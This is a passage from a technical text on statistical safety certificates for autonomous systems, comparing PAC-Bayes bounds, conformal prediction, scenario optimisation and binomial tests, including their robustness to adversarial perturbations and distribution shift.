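These limits are much closer to the measured rates than the arm's limit was in the earlier paper, probably because the priors had already learned most of the task. In one hardware test, the error rate of 13.3% was slightly above the limit, but this means little because one fewer error in the 30 trials would have lowered the rate to 10%. Across all the hardware tests, 34 rollouts would have failed, and the predictors missed two of them.

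As with conformal calibration, the overall error rate is a poor measure when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which one rollout in eight fails and the predictor with the lowest possible error rate never predicts a failure, however much data it has.

They therefore derive class-conditional bounds, which limit the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successes that trigger a false alarm. A designer can weight these two shares in training. The missed share is the rate of missed failures divided by the overall failure rate. Because the overall failure rate is unknown, the proof replaces it with a lower limit estimated from the data. In simulation, the measured shares stayed close to their limits across the whole range of weightings.

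But dividing by a small number makes the bound much looser. At the driving example's KL divergence and confidence, the square-root term is 5.6 percentage points. If a quarter of the environments end in failure, the term grows fourfold, to 22 points. If only one in 200 ends in failure, it grows 200-fold and the bound is vacuous. Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of observed failures is enough to achieve a bound, but in their theorem as stated, the number required keeps growing as failures become rarer. They acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate may need a very large sample.

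The paper also compares its method with conformal prediction. It shows that when conformal predictors are calibrated on different data sets, many of them miss more failures than the target allows, because their guarantee is marginal rather than calibration-conditional. According to the paper, a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees exists but is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. That isn't true of split conformal prediction, which needs only a higher rank for its threshold to give such a guarantee.

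### Tuning a conformal score and its threshold together

A team that wants to improve its danger score must normally tune it on some of its collisions and calibrate the conformal threshold on the others. In *PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Sharma, Veer and colleagues (2023) use PAC-Bayes theory to do both on the same collisions.

Sharma and colleagues use a posterior over the score's parameters, and each draw gets its own conformal threshold, computed from all the calibration data. Because the threshold depends on every case, the errors on different cases are not independent and the usual PAC-Bayes proof doesn't apply directly. They prove a new bound of almost the same form. A team using the bound calibrates for a stricter miss rate than it needs, and the larger the gap between the two rates, the larger the KL divergence it can allow. For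 example, suppose a team has 1,000 cases, wants a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, and calibrates for 5%. It can then allow a KL divergence of about 10, enough to move 20 parameters by one prior standard deviation each. Calibrating for 2% raises this limit to about 45 but makes the prediction sets larger to begin with.

The researchers tested the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits and then applied to noisy, rotated ones. With 1,000 calibration images, tuning on one half and calibrating on the other produced larger prediction sets than not tuning, because the tuning overfitted. The KL budget prevented this. But the paper reports only modest gains, and those are relative to thresholds chosen with Hoeffding's inequality. The split-data method still had the advantage when the researchers used the exact formula for it.

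### From a random policy to a single one

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to the average violation probability over the posterior, so it certifies a procedure that draws a new policy at random for every rollout. Engineers, however, usually want to install one policy and keep it. Suppose 0.75% of the policies in the posterior always crash and the others never do. The average violation probability is then 0.75%, but a manufacturer that draws one policy and copies it to every car has a 0.75% chance of installing one that always crashes. For any posterior with this average, Markov's inequality implies that a single draw has at most a 10% chance of having a violation probability above 7.5%.

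For a monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe", one solution is a majority vote over the whole posterior. When the vote is wrong, networks holding at least half of the posterior's weight are wrong too, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the posterior's average error rate, or 1.5% in the example. The monitor must then run many sampled networks at every check. Combining outputs doesn't work for steering, because if half of the policies pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their commands steers into it.

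Boroujeni and colleagues instead use a bound for a single draw. It replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior and prior densities at the drawn policy, and its confidence level accounts for randomness in both the draw and the data. To pick the best of ten draws, they assign each a tenth of β. The resulting bound is loose. With 32 disturbance sequences and 90% confidence, their recommended setting adds 0.19 to a cost between 0 and 1, even if the density ratio adds nothing. The controllers' measured test costs were between 0.07 and 0.09.

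Robots using controllers drawn from the posterior collided in less than 1% of test runs, compared with about 5% for robots trained only to minimise the cost on the training sequences. The architecture also guarantees stability for every setting of the weights, so disturbances of finite total energy can't make the robots' motion grow without limit. The stability guarantee isn't statistical, but it requires a known model of the robots and doesn't rule out collisions.

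For some costs, the average of the posterior is a safe choice. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, studies linear systems whose cost is the sum of the squared deviations and control inputs. This cost has no maximum, so the standard bound doesn't apply, and Herceg derives one for normally distributed disturbances. The cost is a convex function of the parameters, which describe how the controlled system responds to disturbances, so the cost of the average response is at most the average cost over the posterior. The certificate therefore also holds for one fixed controller, with a correction term when it is computed from data. In simulations of a simple system with a position and a velocity, this controller had lower costs on new disturbances than one fitted directly to a small data set. However, the certificate limits only an average cost, and the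 convexity argument doesn't apply to pass/fail outcomes such as a crash.

The simplest way to certify a single policy is to draw one from the posterior, keep it fixed and apply the binomial bound to the results of fresh tests. However, this uses the test data that the PAC-Bayes method was meant to save.

### Opponents as part of the environment

The proof requires the environments to be i.i.d., both in training and in use. As in scenario optimisation, they can include an opponent who reacts to the robot, as long as the opponent's rule for reacting is drawn independently from the same distribution each time. Farid and colleagues call their hidden-obstacle setting "adversarial in nature" because the obstacles are placed where the drone can't see them. The bound held there because the same placement rule generated the training and test environments and didn't change in response to the trained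 predictor.

An opponent who studies the posterior and then chooses the environment violates the bound's assumption about how environments are drawn. Drawing a new policy for each rollout may make attacks harder, because a situation that defeats one policy may not defeat the next, but the bound doesn't guarantee this. The average would also be 0.0075 if every policy in the posterior failed in the same 0.75% of environments, and the opponent would then need only one of those.

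Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to a changed distribution of environments, as long as its KL divergence from the training distribution stays below a stated number. In their test, obstacles were larger on average in deployment than in training, giving a divergence of 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the failure rate was 19.7% and the measured rate was 8.2%. Allowing the same divergence in the driving example would raise the bound from 0.75% to about 6.4%. An opponent who always recreates one rare crash would cause a divergence far larger than any such allowance. Other PAC-Bayes variants cover bounded changes to each input or data that arrive one case at a time.

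## Where the methods give the same number and where they do not

A team that sees 3 failures in 10,000 tests of a finished component can certify a violation probability of at most 0.0013 at β = 0.001. It gets the same limit from 10,000 calibration scores if it decides beforehand to leave the 3 largest above its conformal threshold. A convex scenario program with 10,000 scenarios and four design variables also gives 0.0013. In all three cases, the limit is the ε that solves B(3; 10,000, ε) = 0.001. The PAC-Bayes limit for the driving agent, 0.0075, comes from a calculation that doesn't reduce to this binomial sum.

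The agreement has led to mistakes because the methods differ in what the team must decide before looking at the data.

### A threshold is a one-variable design

Suppose a team has n scores, R₁ to Rₙ, and has decided to leave the r largest above its threshold q. It can find the threshold by solving

$$\min_q\; q \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i \le q \;\text{ for all but } r \text{ of the scores.}$$

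This is a scenario program with one design variable and r discarded scenarios. Its solution is the (n−r)-th smallest score, which is the conformal threshold. For the 999 calibration collisions and the 1% target used earlier, r is 9.

O'Sullivan and colleagues use this program to recover the conformal guarantees from scenario theory. The general bound for discarded scenarios multiplies its sum by a factor, which was 92,378 for ten variables and ten discards. With a single variable the factor is 1, and the condition becomes B(r; n, ε) ≤ β.

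The same result follows directly from counting. Assume the scores are independent and continuous, and let q_ε be the value that a fresh score exceeds with probability ε. The threshold's violation probability V is above ε exactly when the threshold lies below q_ε, which happens when at most r of the n scores exceed q_ε. Each score exceeds it with probability ε, so

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) = B(r;\, n,\, \varepsilon).$$

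The distribution with this tail is Beta(r+1, n−r), the same law as for conformal miss rates, and its mean is (r+1)/(n+1).

The derivation also explains the match with the binomial tail bound. An alarm fixed at q_ε would miss a fraction ε of unsafe cases, and B(r; n, ε) is the chance that it misses at most r of the n unsafe cases in a test.

### Average bounds for larger designs

With more than one design variable, conformal reasoning still gives a bound on the average violation probability. O'Sullivan and colleagues take a convex program with d variables and score each of N+1 cases by how close it comes to violating the best design for all of them. The d support constraints have the highest scores, so the conformal ranking argument gives the same average bound as scenario theory, d/(N+1). Their proof covers only fully supported programs with no discarded cases.

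For a program with N scenarios, d variables and r discarded scenarios, scenario theory gives an average violation probability of at most (r+d)/(N+1), provided that the program is fully supported and the designer removes the support constraints in rounds, d at a time. For other removal rules, the bound on the average is multiplied by a large factor. With 3,260 scenarios, ten variables and ten discards, (r+d)/(N+1) is 0.61%, but the factor is 92,378, which makes the bound for other rules useless.

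Calafiore (2026), in a follow-up subtitled *Discarded Constraints and Modular Risk Allocation*, proves the bound without that factor for a wider class of procedures. When the procedure is run again with one new scenario added to the N, the design stays the same and satisfies the new scenario unless that scenario is one of the r discarded or one of those that determine the design. If at most d scenarios determine the design, these two groups contain at most r+d of the N+1 scenarios, and the new scenario is equally likely to be any of the N+1.

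This proof doesn't need convexity, but it does need stability, meaning that removing a scenario from outside both groups must leave the design unchanged. Calafiore warns that some removal rules lack this property. Choosing the discards that lower the objective most can violate it, because a scenario with no influence on the final design may have ruled out a better choice of discards.

Calafiore also states that the result is only an average and gives no general limit that holds with confidence 1−β. The difference matters to a team with only one design. If the average is 0.61% and the team knows nothing else about the distribution, Markov's inequality still allows a chance of up to 61% that its design has a violation probability of 1% or more.

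### Three cars and a learned safe region

The best-known attempt to use the equivalence is Lin and Bansal's certificate for three simulated cars. They want to find the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the cars will collide within the time horizon however well the controller steers, because every state outside it is safe. The system has nine state variables, too many for a grid calculation, so they train a neural network with a method called DeepReach to estimate how close the cars will come to colliding.

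If the network were exact, every state with a positive output would be safe. Because it isn't, Lin and Bansal accept only states whose output is above a higher cutoff. Their earlier method raised the cutoff until no sampled state failed, so a few isolated errors in the network could eliminate much of the safe region. The new method allows some sampled states to fail, but the violation probability it certifies is higher.

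They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which they consider small enough for the remaining doubt not to matter in practice. With no failures, the certified region had a volume of 0.56 and was at least 99.999% safe. Accepting some failures increased the volume by 45%, to 0.81, but lowered the certified safety level to 99.974%, a 26-fold increase in the permitted share of unsafe states.

Lin and Bansal's count of 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples comes from the same three-car problem. That sample size is the smallest that certifies 99.999% safety at β = 10⁻¹⁶ when there are no failures. With 731 failures, the binomial tail bound on the failure probability at the same β is 0.0265%, which gives a safety level of about 99.973%. This is within 0.001 percentage points of the level for the larger region, although Lin and Bansal don't say that the count comes from that region.

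Their other remedy is to retrain the network on simulated outcomes, with less weight on errors in the cautious direction. At a required safety level of 99.99%, this increased the three-car region from 0.782 to 0.8. For a simulated rocket landing between no-go zones, no region met the requirement before retraining, but one with a volume of 0.19 did afterwards.

One controller steers all three cars, so the certificate would not apply if someone else drove the third. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

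### Coppola and Mazo's objection

Lin and Bansal derive their certificate once from scenario optimisation and once from conformal prediction, and arrive at the same inequality:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

where k is the number of failures among the N samples. Coppola and Mazo object that the conformal theorem guarantees something else, and illustrate this with a calibration set of only two cases.

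Each case scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Suppose the team decides in advance to discard the higher of the two scores and use the lower as the threshold. If at least one case was safe, the threshold is 0 and the conformal prediction for a new case is "safe". If both were unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the prediction is "safe or unsafe", which can't be wrong. The theorem gives a confidence of 0.9², or 81%, that the prediction's error rate is at most 90%.

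Now suppose that 95% of all cases are unsafe. The prediction "safe" is then wrong 95% of the time, which is over the limit. The theorem still holds, because in about 90% of calibration sets both cases are unsafe and the team gets the uninformative prediction. If the team draws one safe and one unsafe case, it might conclude with 81% confidence that at most 90% of cases are unsafe. That conclusion would be false every time the procedure predicts "safe". Coppola and Mazo therefore argue that the theorem guarantees how often the prediction set will be good enough but does not estimate the failure rate.

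They are right about what the theorem states, but their example also contains a valid test. Suppose the team announces the 90% limit only when the prediction is "safe". If 95% of cases are unsafe, it makes a false announcement for 9.75% of calibration sets. This figure never exceeds 19%, whatever the true failure rate, so the test meets the requirement for 81% confidence. It is the binomial test with one failure allowed, and the binomial bound also gives a limit of 90% after one failure in two tests. The problem therefore lies in inferring the failure rate from the prediction set, and a team that counts failures directly avoids it.

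Coppola and Mazo make the same criticism of two other papers on certifying autonomous systems. In one of these, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager claim that the conformal guarantee reduces to the Clopper–Pearson interval for pass/fail data. Coppola and Mazo reject that claim, but leave open whether a different formulation of conformal prediction could estimate failure rates.

### Choosing the level after counting

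O'Sullivan and colleagues also object to how Lin and Bansal set the target error rate in the conformal proof. Lin and Bansal set it to (k+1)/(N+1), where k is the number of failures they observed, but the theorem requires the team to fix the rate before it sees the calibration data. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the corresponding objection to the scenario proof, since the number of discards must also be fixed in advance.

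The order matters because each number of discards has its own chance β of giving a false limit, and a team that chooses the number after counting the failures may choose one whose limit is false. For example, suppose a fifth of all states fail, β is 5% and the team has two samples. The team counts the failures, sets the threshold at the largest score among the sampled states that passed, and uses the limit for that count. The share of states above this threshold then exceeds the limit 6% of the time instead of 5%.

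However, Lin and Bansal need a limit only for the region they sampled from, and there they can count failures after sampling. If they fixed the region before sampling, each sampled state is an independent pass/fail test, and their inequality is the binomial tail bound, B(k; N, ε) ≤ β, which is valid for any number of failures k. The published safety level is then valid as an ordinary test result.

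One gap remains because Lin and Bansal compute the safety level for many cutoffs and suggest using the results to choose a region. With an ordinary β, this would be the same mistake as testing many monitors and certifying the best one. It hardly matters at β = 10⁻¹⁶, because even with a million cutoffs listed in advance, the chances of a false limit would add up to at most 10⁻¹⁰.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak repair the conformal version instead. With K calibration samples, the number of failures can be anything from 0 to K, so they give each of the K+1 possible counts a share β/(K+1) of the permitted error. The limits for all counts then hold together with confidence 1−β, and the team can use the one for the count it observes. They compared this with the holdout method on an oscillator whose state they wanted to enclose in an ellipsoid, using β = 10⁻⁹ and averaging over 50 trials:

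| Samples | Holdout limit | Repaired conformal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The correction raises the limit only slightly when there are many samples, because the limit depends on K only through the logarithm of K+1. For Lin and Bansal's 731 failures, it would raise the limit from 0.0265% to 0.0280%. The corrected limit is useful to a team that will deploy the set produced by the conformal threshold, but a team that only wants the failure rate of the original set has no reason to use it.

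### Does one method need less data?

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak also prove that conformal prediction and the one-variable scenario program produce identical sets when both retain the same number of samples. Yet they advise against conformal prediction for guarantees that must hold with high confidence, partly because they find it needs more data. They recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation for finding a design and its guarantee together. They consider conformal prediction useful for improving a poor set.

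Part of the difference in data comes from how the two methods were set up. In one comparison, both had 1,047 samples and a 5% error level. The standard conformal rank leaves out 51 samples, while the scenario program discarded only 6 and therefore gave a larger set. However, the conformal rank controls only the average error, and the true error exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets. The scenario program was designed to keep the true error below 5% except with probability β = 10⁻⁹. Using the binomial sum to choose the number of discards at that confidence gives 15 for both methods.

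Another comparison uses a sample of 72,347, chosen to keep the conformal coverage within half a percentage point of 95%. This requirement is stricter than an upper limit on the error because it also rules out coverage that is too high. A team that only wants to limit failures doesn't need it.

The data requirements do differ when the team also has to find the design. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using 3,000 samples of the oscillator when fitting a region made from two bell-shaped functions. The first, called wait-and-judge, fits the region to all 3,000 samples and then counts the support constraints. The second fits the region to some of the samples and tests it on the rest. The paper makes the same comparison for a simulated quadrotor drone with six state variables, again with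 β = 10⁻⁹.

| System | Wait-and-judge limit | Time | Best holdout limit | Split (design + test) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 3.5% | 22 minutes | 1.8% | 1,500 + 1,500 | 10–15 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 5.1% | 5.5 hours | 1.9% | 1,000 + 2,000 | 35–50 seconds |

Wait-and-judge is slow because it solves the program again with each sample removed in turn. The best holdout limits were chosen from nine splits the researchers tried, but at this β, allowing for that choice would barely change them. Very uneven splits did badly. The limit was 87% with only 10 of the 3,000 oscillator samples for testing, and 78% with only 10 for design, because the region was then so small.

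These results differ from the earlier ten-variable example, in which using all the data for both purposes gave half the limit of a split, because that example was convex and fitting these regions is not. If the oscillator problem had been convex, its two design variables and 3,000 samples would have given a limit of about 0.8%, less than half the best holdout result. A team with a convex problem and few variables should therefore use all its data for the design, and a team with a nonconvex problem should compute both limits or hold out a test set.

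### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the team still has to decide when it collects the data. The opponent does not affect the choice, because the basic forms of all these methods require the opponent's behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as in the tests.

If the component is finished, the team should run it on fresh cases and use the binomial tail bound. Presenting the same calculation as conformal prediction or scenario optimisation adds conditions but does not tighten the bound.

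If a monitor lacks only an alarm threshold, split conformal prediction can set and certify one on the same cases. If the team needs a limit that holds for its own calibration set, and not just on average, it can use the binomial sum to choose, before seeing the scores, how many to leave out. If the threshold is already fixed and the team only wants to know the monitor's miss rate, the task is to test a finished component.

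Scenario optimisation is the natural choice when the problem is convex and the team has several variables to set. For a nonconvex design, the compression bounds work well if a small part of the data determined the result. Otherwise, a holdout test is likely to give a tighter bound. If simulation takes little compute, the team can generate new test cases instead of holding back training data.

PAC-Bayes theory is most useful when every rollout is needed for training and the team has a good starting policy. Its bound is competitive only if training stays close to that policy, as it did when the driving team chose among 1,000 prepared policies. The team must also accept a certificate for a randomly drawn policy.

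## When the adversary is limited in what it can change

If a team can state a limit on what an adversary can change, it doesn't have to assume that the adversary will behave in use as it did in the tests. The limit can apply to each situation, such as how far someone can alter a camera image, or to the distribution of situations, such as how much more often someone can make dangerous ones arise.

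### Scoring each situation by its worst outcome

Suppose each sampled driving situation specifies the road, the weather and the other traffic, including the moment when another car cuts in. An adversary drives that car and can cut in up to half a second earlier or later than the sampled moment. Under worst-case scoring, the team counts the situation as a failure if *any* timing within that range leads to a crash.

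Let A(x) be the set of actions the adversary may take in situation x, and let F(x,a) be 1 if the component fails and 0 if it doesn't. The worst-case score is

$$Z(x) = \max_{a \in A(x)} F(x,a).$$

This score depends only on x, so independent situations give independent scores, and the binomial bound limits the probability that Z(x) is 1. F(x,a) never exceeds Z(x), whatever rule the adversary uses to choose its action, so the actual failure rate stays within the same limit.

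The adversary can therefore know the component, the test results and the current situation before it acts, and it can change tactics every day. But it must stay within A(x) and can't influence which situations arise. If the outcome also depends on chance events such as sensor noise, the team can include them in x, which in effect lets the adversary foresee them.

If some allowed timing causes a crash in 40 of the driving team's 10,000 test situations, instead of the original 3, the limit at β = 0.001 rises from 0.0013 to 0.0064.

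### Why a search for attacks is not enough

To establish that only those 40 situations are bad, the team has to rule out every allowed timing in the other 9,960. An attack algorithm can't do this because, as in the Go experiments, a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. If the search finds 40 bad situations but the true number is 240, the team would certify a limit of 0.64% when the true worst-case rate is probably around 2.4%.

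The team needs an upper bound on the worst outcome instead. A method that computes such a bound is sound if it never classifies a situation as safe when an allowed action could cause a failure. It may fail to confirm that some safe situations are safe, and the team must count every unresolved situation as a failure. If a sound method finds 40 crashes and leaves another 200 situations unresolved, the failure count is 240 and the certified limit is 2.9%. A very loose method leaves so many situations unresolved that the certificate is useless.

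The bound must also cover the whole rollout. An attacker who alters the camera images may mislead the ordinary controller as well as the monitor, so that the car takes a different path and its camera captures different images. Checking each recorded image separately would miss this.

### Robust conformal prediction

For a monitor with a conformal threshold, the worst-case score of a collision is the largest distance the monitor could predict after an allowed change to its input, because the monitor can miss a collision when it predicts a large distance. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use such scores.

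The first is to compute an upper bound on the worst-case score of each calibration case and set the threshold from these bounds. The exact worst-case scores of the calibration cases and a new case are exchangeable, so the new case's score exceeds a threshold set from the exact calibration scores with probability at most α. The guarantee also holds for the attacked score, because it can't exceed the worst-case score and loose bounds only raise the threshold.

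The second is to calibrate as usual and do the extra work at run time. The monitor receives an input that someone may have altered by up to a radius r, so the original lies within r of it. The monitor computes a lower bound on the distance it would predict for any input within r of the one it received, and sounds the alarm if this bound is at or below the threshold. Since the bound can't exceed the prediction for the original input, the usual guarantee still holds.

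The first way suits a monitor that checks the road ten times a second, because all the heavy computation is done before deployment. If no allowed change can move any prediction by more than 2 metres, both ways amount to sounding the alarm at 10 metres instead of 8.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers that output a set of labels. Coverage is the share of images whose set includes the correct label. The attacker makes a small change to the pixels, usually measured by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single value).

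*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction to attacks with a limited ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered about 90% of unaltered images but only about 30% of attacked ones.

### Randomised smoothing

Gendler and colleagues limit the attacker's influence by averaging the score over many noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. When an attacker moves the image by much less than σ, the noisy copies of the original and of the attacked image are nearly the same collection, so their averages can't differ much. For a score between 0 and 1 with average p on the original image, the average after an attack of radius r is at most

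$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method raises the threshold by the same rule.

A common score is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to a label. With this score, a threshold of 0.90 keeps every label with an average probability of at least 10%. If σ is twice the attack radius, the threshold rises to 0.963, so the set keeps every label with an average probability of at least 3.7%. More noise would reduce this increase, but it would also obscure the image. Gendler and colleagues found that classifiers performing poorly on noisy images often give large, uninformative sets.

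The proof needs the exact average, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from a finite number of noisy copies without correcting for the error, and they left a bound on that error to future work. Their guarantee therefore didn't cover the procedure they ran. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, supplied the correction, but it enlarges the prediction sets. With 1,024 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.058 to the threshold in the example. The allowance for the attack then brings the threshold to 0.987, so only labels with an average probability below 1.3% can drop out. The method also lowers the scores of each new image to allow for sampling error in those scores. According to Jeary and colleagues, the corrected sets often contain every label. Yan,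 Romano and Weng therefore add two ways to shrink them, changing how the network is trained and transforming the scores afterwards.

Later methods use the noisy copies more efficiently. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, use the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of just the average, which gives tighter bounds. They still list the large number of noisy copies as a limitation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number to one per image. It also reports that smoothed scores lose coverage under attack if the sets stay at their ordinary size, so the sets must still be enlarged.

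### Verified and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Jeary and colleagues use neural-network verifiers instead of noise. These programs bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The simplest kind starts with an interval for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each later value. This is fast and sound, but the intervals can become much wider than necessary. Exact verifiers avoid the excess width but require a lot of computation.

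Verification works for several norms, and for both classifiers and networks that predict a number, such as a distance. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.02 and a 90% target, Jeary and colleagues obtained sets nearly the same size as those from ordinary conformal prediction and smaller than those from corrected smoothing. However, the bounds loosen as networks grow. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, could not apply the method to ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes.

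Massena and colleagues constrain every layer so that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. The largest possible change in the score is then a known constant times the perturbation radius. Adding this amount to the threshold takes almost no time.

| Data and method | ℓ2 radius | Average set size | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary conformal | none | 1.14 of 10 | 90.3% |
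| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz network | 0.03 | 1.72 of 10 | 94.9% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 0.02 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz network | 0.02 | 111 of 1,000 | 97.4% |

The smoothing result for ImageNet comes from the 2024 method with 1,024 noisy copies, which took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Lipschitz network. The comparison puts smoothing at some disadvantage, because the network it used had not been specially trained to handle noise. But on CIFAR-10, a network with such training also returned all ten classes for every image when smoothing used only 64 noisy copies.

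Even the better ImageNet result leaves 111 candidates, and the radii are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker spreads a change of 0.03 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by about a seventh of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Camera noise could easily exceed that.

Massena and colleagues' guarantee for Lipschitz networks covers only the ℓ2 norm, and networks based on attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, are generally not Lipschitz.

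### Measuring the damage instead of preventing it

A team may prefer to keep its small prediction sets and find out how much an attack could reduce coverage. Gendler and colleagues gave a theorem that derives the coverage guaranteed under attack from the calibration scores. Massena and colleagues found that the proof mistakenly treats this coverage level as fixed in advance, although it depends on the same scores that set the threshold. They found the same mistake in a proposition by Zargarbashi and colleagues.

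Their replacement uses m fresh evaluation cases. For any radius, the team counts the cases whose worst-case score exceeds the threshold and applies the binomial bound. To cover every radius at once, the team can divide the permitted error probability by 2m−2 and add a correction of 1/m.

Requiring the limits on the miss rate to hold for all radii together raises them slightly. Suppose 500 of 5,000 evaluation cases could exceed the threshold at some radius, and the permitted error probability is 0.0001. The limit is then 11.7% for that radius alone and 12.6% if the limits for all radii must hold together. These limits apply to the threshold in use, whereas the robust sets above have a marginal guarantee.

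### Calibrating on attacked images

Another approach is to attack the calibration images and set the threshold from the results. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the attack at test time is stronger or weaker than the one used in calibration. Their attack takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error. At a strength of 8/255, it can change each pixel value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. In the ℓ2 norm, such a change to a CIFAR-10 image can be 58 times as large as the 0.03 above.

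Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack shifts the range of later attacks that the sets can withstand. In their CIFAR-10 tests with an ordinarily trained network and a 90% target, calibrating at 8/255 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 moved this range to between 13/255 and 18/255. But the sets contained about eight of the ten classes with calibration at 8/255, and more at 16/255. Training the network on attacked images made the sets much smaller, as the following results for calibration at 8/255 show.

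| Attack strength in training | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 8/255 | Coverage at 14/255 | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.9–8.0 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7–3.0 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1–1.2 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.3–1.8 |

In the last two rows, the weakest attack reduces coverage the most. Every change of at most 2/255 is also a change of at most 8/255, so the worst attack at 8/255 must reduce coverage to 70.7% or less for the network trained at 12/255. The attack used in calibration left coverage at 90.0%, so it was far from the worst. The network had probably learned to recognise the traces of strong single-step attacks. Calibrating on these attacks gave no protection against a weaker one, whereas a proven upper bound would have covered it.

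### Attackers with other aims

Robust sets protect against missed dangers, but an attacker may want false alarms. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that makes prediction sets as large as possible, without needing to know the defender's threshold. Against a driving monitor, a similar attack would trigger the fallback policy repeatedly. A robust threshold makes this easier because the alarm is already more sensitive. To guard against this, the team would have to calibrate a second threshold on worst-case scores for safe situations.

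An attacker might also alter the calibration data. Zargarbashi and colleagues derive bounds for limited changes to the images or labels. If the attacker can replace a few scores with any values, a simple defence is to choose a higher rank for the threshold. In the example with 999 calibration collisions, the usual threshold is the 990th smallest score. After any five scores are replaced, the 995th smallest is still at least as large as the original 990th, so using the 995th protects against five replacements.

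### Worst-case scenario programs and PAC-Bayes bounds

In a scenario program, the team requires the design to satisfy each sampled case under every allowed action:

$$\max_{a \in A} f(x, \delta_i, a) \le 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,N.$$

The maximum of convex functions is convex, so a convex program remains convex and still has at most one support constraint per design variable. The monitor with ten weights therefore still needs 3,260 scenarios for a risk level of 1% at β = 0.000001, no matter how many actions the adversary has.

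The maximum is hard to compute, though sometimes there is a formula. If a constraint is a weighted sum of the design variables and the adversary can change each weight by up to r, the worst case adds r times the sum of the variables' absolute values to that weighted sum. If the team instead checks a list of typical adversary actions, the guarantee covers only those actions.

PAC-Bayes bounds need no new proof either, since the original proof only requires each policy's failures in different situations to be independent. The team replaces R̂(Q) with the average share of training situations in which some allowed action defeats the policy. For the driving agent with a KL divergence of 50, if this share is 0.4% instead of 0.03%, the limit rises from 0.75% to 1.6%. The limit holds even if the adversary knows before acting which policy the system has drawn.

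Computing this average could be expensive, because each of the 300 million rollouts needed to estimate the ordinary average would become a worst-case calculation.

### When the adversary changes the distribution

Worst-case scoring leaves the choice of situations to chance. To cover an adversary who influences that choice, let P be the distribution in the tests and P′ the distribution in use. Suppose the adversary can raise the probability of any event by a factor of at most Γ. Failure is one such event, so

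$$P'(\text{failure}) \le \Gamma\, P(\text{failure}) \le \Gamma\varepsilon.$$

With Γ = 100, the driving agent's limit rises from 0.0013 to 0.13. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the adversary might use all its influence to make failures more likely. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% against such an adversary, the team needs a limit of 0.0001 in its tests, which takes 69,075 rollouts without a failure at β = 0.001. For a conformal monitor, the team can divide the target miss rate by Γ. A 1% target then becomes 0.01% and needs at least 9,999 calibration collisions.

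One attacker who fits this model draws 100 random situations from the test distribution and picks the most dangerous one. This makes no event more than 100 times as likely, so an agent with a true failure rate of 0.13% can fail at most 13% of the time. At least one of the 100 situations causes a crash about 12% of the time, close to that limit.

Another way to limit the adversary is by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is at most τ, the failure rate in use is at most ε + τ. This bound covers an adversary who takes complete control of a fraction τ of drives and leaves the rest alone.

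| Allowed change | Limit on the driving agent's failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13% |
| Any event up to 10 times as likely | 1.3% |
| Any event up to 100 times as likely | 13% |
| Any event up to 1,000 times as likely | No useful limit |
| Full control of one drive in 1,000 | 0.23% |
| Full control of one drive in 100 | 1.1% |

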